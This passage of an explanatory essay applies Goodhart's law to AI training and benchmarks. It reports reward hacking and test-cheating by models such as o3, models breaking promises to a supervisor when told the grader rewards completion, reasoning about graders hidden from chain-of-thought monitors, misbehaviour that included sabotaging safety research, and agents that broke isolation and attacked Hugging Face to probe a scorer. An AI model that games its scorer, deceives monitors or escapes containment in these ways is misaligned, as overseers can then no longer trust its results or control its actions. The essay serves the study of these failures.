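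Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was based on the amount of case citations, legal jargon and words in the response, regardless of whether the answer was right. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7%.

A simpler explanation for what the study's title calls "strategic abstention" is that the model ran out of room. The instructions asked for the answer on the last line, but the software cut off every response at 256 tokens. Because longer responses earned a higher reward, they grew until they reached the limit and lost their last line. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned not to commit itself or ran out of room, and that a test with a higher limit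 would settle it.

They also don't show whether the model became worse at law. Of the roughly 35 questions it still answered in the larger test, it got 66% right, compared with 56% before training. On a smaller set of 84 questions from the training run, it answered only five after training and got one right.

This is an extreme case, because the measure had no built-in connection with correctness. Whether it counts as a reversal depends on the scoring. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. That score stayed close to zero throughout, because guessing and not answering both average zero.

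### Measures that rose without harm

Experiments don't support the claim in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), that reward hacking is the "inevitable consequence" of reducing complex human aims to a simple score and then optimizing it. In about four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' runs, the true reward did not rise and then fall.

Optimizing against an imperfect measure does not always make results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a reward model that rates every answer too high by the same amount. The model still ranks the answers correctly, as a lender's rule does when all applicants game it equally, so best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, does no harm at any n. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and co-authors in which the true reward can keep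 improving as optimization increases, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then improve.

Sometimes a system's score improves but its performance on the intended task does not. *Optimizing the Score* describes a prompt change that raised the match between a system's explanations and the reference explanations from 23% to 80%. The system had copied the wording of the references and was no more precise at its actual task, finding defects.

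In another study, optimization brought a real improvement. Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, optimized a language model's instructions for simulated household tasks, leaving the model itself unchanged. When they optimized only the part about checking and correcting its own actions, its success rate on new tasks rose from 64% to 76%. One new instruction was to open closed containers before taking things out. But the reward came from an exact check of whether the task was complete, so the measure hardly differed from the goal and left little to exploit.

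### Which outcomes appeared, and who predicted them

A reversal has now appeared under very different kinds and amounts of pressure.

| Setting | Pressure | Outcome for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, imitated gold model | Up to 60,000 answers | Reversal |
| Best-of-n, pass/fail checker (theory) | Many attempts | Plateau |
| Exact optimization in small worlds | Up to the maximum | Reversal in 19.3% of runs |
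| Reinforcement learning on medical rubrics | 600 steps | Reversal after about 240 |
| Reinforcement learning on legal style | 476 steps | Fewer correct answers, no clear loss of skill |

Shrinkage occurred alongside the reversals, since the measure overstated the gain in each case. There is less direct evidence on loss of correlation, because most of these experiments report averages rather than how well the measure ranks the answers that survive selection.

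Theorists had described the reversal in advance, but only in outline. Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal mechanism allowed for it in 2018, and Gao and colleagues note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model had already produced very similar curves in toy examples. Neither was precise enough to predict the n or the number of training steps at which the gold score would start to fall. Gao and colleagues predicted the curve from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000, but only after fitting it to gold scores for smaller n. A developer could not do this without some way of observing how well her goal was being met.

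## Whether AI systems and their developers respond to measures strategically

Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial Goodhart in their 2022 experiment because their models were too weak to manipulate anything. Models are now far more capable, and some write out a plan for cheating on a test before carrying it out. If a model uses information about how its scorer works to decide what to do, it is responding to the measure in the economists' sense, and economists' findings about people who respond to a target may apply to it directly.

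### Habits and reward-seeking

A system can use a loophole without recognising it as one. In 2016 OpenAI reported that a system it had trained on a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, discusses this case. The system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was cheating. Training had instilled a habit by making a high-scoring pattern of movement more common.

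The alternative is *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for a model that represents its grader (whatever process scores its output) and whose beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

Two pupils might both write long essays for different reasons. One has found by trial and error that long essays get better marks, while the other has read the marking scheme, which gives points for length. A reader could not tell from the essays which pupil had read the scheme. But if the school announces that it will now deduct points for length, the pupil who read the scheme will shorten her next essay, while the other, who never reads announcements, will keep writing long ones until his marks fall.

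Where a loophole lies is a poor guide to whether a model exploits it strategically or from habit. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking into four levels, from exploiting surface features such as length to tampering with the test environment, and describe a "phase transition" at which a system starts to treat its evaluator as something to manipulate. But a reward-seeking model could write long answers, and a model could learn to tamper with tests purely from habit.

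Removing a loophole can show whether a model depends on it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics problems that came with a hint. The model learned to copy the hint and failed when the hint was missing or wrong. It clearly depended on the loophole, but a habit of copying is enough to explain this without assuming that the model acted strategically.

### What models state about their own cheating

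METR's 2025 report is mostly about o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. After one such attempt, METR asked it whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. Instructions not to cheat had almost no effect on the task where METR tried them. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

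Ignorance of what the user wanted cannot explain these results, although on some other tasks o3 consistently answered that its cheating was what the user intended. But a model can know that a user would object to its cheating without cheating for the sake of the score. On one coding task, the model often tried to read stored answers that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled it, and the behaviour looks at least as much like a habit as a deliberate strategy.

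Cheating was also more than 43 times as common on the set of tasks where o3 could see the entire scoring function. A reward-seeking model would behave this way, but METR notes that those tasks may have been harder and that they used different supporting software.

Estimates of how often models are aware that they are cheating depend heavily on how awareness is defined. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks and collected 681 runs in which agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps) had cheated. Another AI model classified what the agents had written. In 17% of the runs, the agent explicitly questioned whether its method was valid. The figure rises to 59% if it includes agents that identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy, and to 92% if it also includes those that only discussed overfitting or whether the method would generalise.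 An agent that presents a shortcut as a success may be cheating openly, or may not have understood that the shortcut defeats the purpose of the task.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that such behaviour is deliberate because models acknowledge the rules before breaking them and because a model that cheats once in a run almost always cheats again. Repetition does rule out chance, but one would also expect it from a habit.

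### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In an experiment similar to announcing a new marking scheme, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described an OpenAI grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise.

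They did this with an early and a late snapshot from the part of o3's training that aimed at capabilities, before any safety training.

| What the documents described the grader as rewarding | Early snapshot breaks its promise | Late snapshot breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, and neither copy was rewarded for keeping or breaking a promise. Both copies read about honesty and about finishing tasks, but their documents differed in who wanted which. Information about the grader was therefore enough to change the late snapshot's behaviour. Lucas's firms could also respond to this kind of information, which an ordinary training algorithm cannot do.

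The same pattern appeared with preferences that have no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Its choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. In one model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training. In the other, it rose only from 2 to 15. Models that have both learned to cheat can therefore differ greatly in how far they follow their beliefs about the grader.

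The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the snapshots lacked the safety training that the released model received. The documents may also have had side effects, since both versions made promise-breaking rarer in the early snapshot than it had been before. The method also cannot show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or wants something that reward protects, such as not being modified. Economists rarely know this about people either, and for their models they need to know only how people respond.

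### Doubts about reading motives from stated reasoning

In March 2026 OpenAI published an analysis of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, during the same training run. The analysis uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. Metagaming became more common in both safety tests and ordinary engineering tasks, and longer reasoning did not account for the increase. In one version of a safety test, the prompt stated that a high score would block the model's deployment. The model reasoned more about being evaluated as training went on in that version, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment.

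More reasoning about oversight did not always accompany worse behaviour. In a test about answering a survey truthfully, such reasoning increased, but the rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it started. OpenAI concluded that the reason for a misaligned action cannot be read directly from the chain of thought. The vocabulary also changed during training, as the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whatever might be grading it.

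In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming appeared in 54.9% of samples at the end of capabilities training and in 2.7% of samples from the released model. Falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or learned not to state its thoughts about grading.

Some evidence suggests that models can act on thoughts about the grader without stating them. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 snapshots wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the stated reasoning mentioned grading.

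A progress report by METR (2025) gives more reason to trust stated reasoning when the task is hard. If a model could use a clue only by reasoning about it, its chain of thought almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. A chain of thought that does not mention cheating is therefore better evidence against an elaborate scheme than against a simple shortcut.

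Another approach is to examine a model's internal state. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) started from the observation that people often cheat when a task is going badly. The researchers used everyday stories that contained no cheating to extract a pattern of internal activity that represents a task going badly. The pattern grew stronger in three models as failures accumulated. It also strengthened over the turns before a model cheated on difficult or impossible coding tasks. Weakening it moderately made one model, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less, but weakening it much further made the model interpret failed tests as passes.

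This uses the human analogy better than pointing out a resemblance would, because it identifies a possible cause in people and tests whether something similar has the same effect in a model. The result was mixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures, so in that model it may reflect only that the task went wrong. Where the pattern does contribute to cheating, this could happen without the model calculating anything about its grader.

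### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and secondarily to steal the answers.

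The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They spent days trying to get round this check, which OpenAI had not implemented. A habit shaped by scores could have led them to look for shortcuts, but it is a poor explanation of their long investigation into how the scorer worked.

The agents also differed somewhat from the self-interested applicants in the economists' models, because some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they put great effort into deceiving the scorer.

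The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the transcripts, though they describe these tools as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the activity. But they based their conclusion about motives on the agents' extensive research into the scorer as well as on the agents' stated reasoning.

Cheating on this scale can ruin a measure even for someone who only wants to observe the model. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended on how it treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

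| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR's standard method is to count the attempts as failures, but this underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

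### An incentive added to existing goals

Manheim and Garrabrant give a formula for cobra effects:

agent's new goal = agent's original goal + regulator's measure.

Suppose a programmer dislikes faking a test result as much as losing £300. If the bonus for passing the test is £100, cheating leaves her £200 worse off, so she stays honest. With a bonus of £400, cheating leaves her £100 better off. When the bonus ends, she no longer has a reason to cheat.

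METR pays skilled workers to attempt its tasks and pays them more for better scores, but they generally seem to have kept their original goals. METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. Part of the difference may be that people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR has occasionally seen.

A training algorithm does not offer a bonus to a system that already knows what it wants. It changes the system until high-scoring behaviour is common. When developers use a KL penalty of strength β, the formula nevertheless has a close mathematical counterpart. The model that best satisfies the training objective gives each answer with a probability such that

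ln(new probability) = ln(starting probability) + score/β − a constant.

The starting model's probabilities stand in for the original goal. For example, suppose the starting model cheats once in a million answers, and cheating scores exactly 1 point more than every other answer. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best model under this objective cheats about 2% of the time. With β = 0.05, it cheats 99.8% of the time. If the developer removes the penalty entirely, nothing in the objective preserves the starting model's low rate of cheating.

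A programmer who dislikes cheating but does it for a bonus keeps that dislike, and it guides her again once the bonus ends. After training, a model has only its new probabilities. METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations, so any cheating there must come from before the evaluation, probably from training. Ending the Hanoi rat bounty ended its influence on residents, but removing a model's reward would not undo what the model has learned.

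Training can also affect more than the behaviour it rewards. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's training environments. These models also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging research on AI safety. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Both groups exploited the same loopholes for the same rewards, so a theory that considers only scores and actions cannot explain the difference in their wider behaviour. That difference seems to depend on how the models interpret cheating in light of their instructions.

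OpenAI ran some of the same tests on its o3 snapshot and found no such misbehaviour, although successful cheating had been very rare in that training run. It is therefore uncertain how widely the Anthropic result applies.

Developers' power over a model's goals should give them an advantage over a ministry, which cannot rewrite its teachers' motives. But as long as the grader rewards the right thing, a model that seeks reward and one that shares its developers' goals can behave identically in training. Both then get the same reward, so training does not favour either one. Punishing the cheating that a monitor catches may also favour cheating that it misses. METR, which raised this risk in 2025, recommends repairing the scoring instead where possible.

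The results about selection and limited resources still hold, because they did not depend on where the agent's goals came from. The advice about secrecy does change. Secrecy still does nothing to stop a habit from forming, but a model that already acts on its beliefs about the scorer is more like a teacher facing a secret exam. It may behave well if it expects an inspection, but this does not show what it will do when it believes that nobody is checking.

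### How developers treat benchmarks

Developers also respond to measures strategically, much more obviously than AI systems do. They compare their systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and a high rank attracts customers and investors. But a benchmark score can be misleading even when the developer hasn't gamed the benchmark.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and co-authors, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the best result. According to the paper, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the best score would on average be about 2 standard errors too high. This is the optimizer's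 curse, except that the developer who chooses the score benefits from the exaggeration and the public is misled. It fits Manheim and Garrabrant's non-causal cobra effect, in which an incentive leads an agent to make a regressional error worse by selection alone.

New votes after the choice would remove that part of the advantage, but they would not help if a developer had adapted a version to the tastes of the site's voters, who really would prefer it. Singh and her co-authors also found that a few large companies received a disproportionate share of the site's data, which they could use to adapt their models in this way. The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed the findings.

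SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software faults from public projects, and a model passes if its repair satisfies a set of automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and stopped treating it as a useful measure of progress in coding. The audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which researchers call *contamination*. Because the projects and their repairs are public, this can happen to a developer who collects ordinary code from the internet and never thinks about the benchmark. Contamination inflates the score without any strategic response, though a developer who notices it and says nothing comes close to responding strategically.

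OpenAI also examined 138 problems that it chose because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% is not an estimate for the rest of the benchmark, because of how OpenAI chose the problems.

| What distorts the score | Does the developer respond to the benchmark? | Likely effect on the score | Remedy |
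|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing only the best of many private results | Yes | Too high | Publish every result, or collect new votes after the choice |
| Accidental contamination | No | Too high | New or secret problems |
| Tests that reject correct answers | No | Too low | Repair the tests |

Narrow tests and leaked answers can together make a benchmark favour memorisation over skill, even if every developer is honest. If a test accepts only one particular repair, a model that has memorised the original repair will pass, while a model that produces a different but equally good one will fail. A developer who chooses between training datasets by their effect on the benchmark will tend to pick the one that contains more leaked answers, and may never find out why it did so well.
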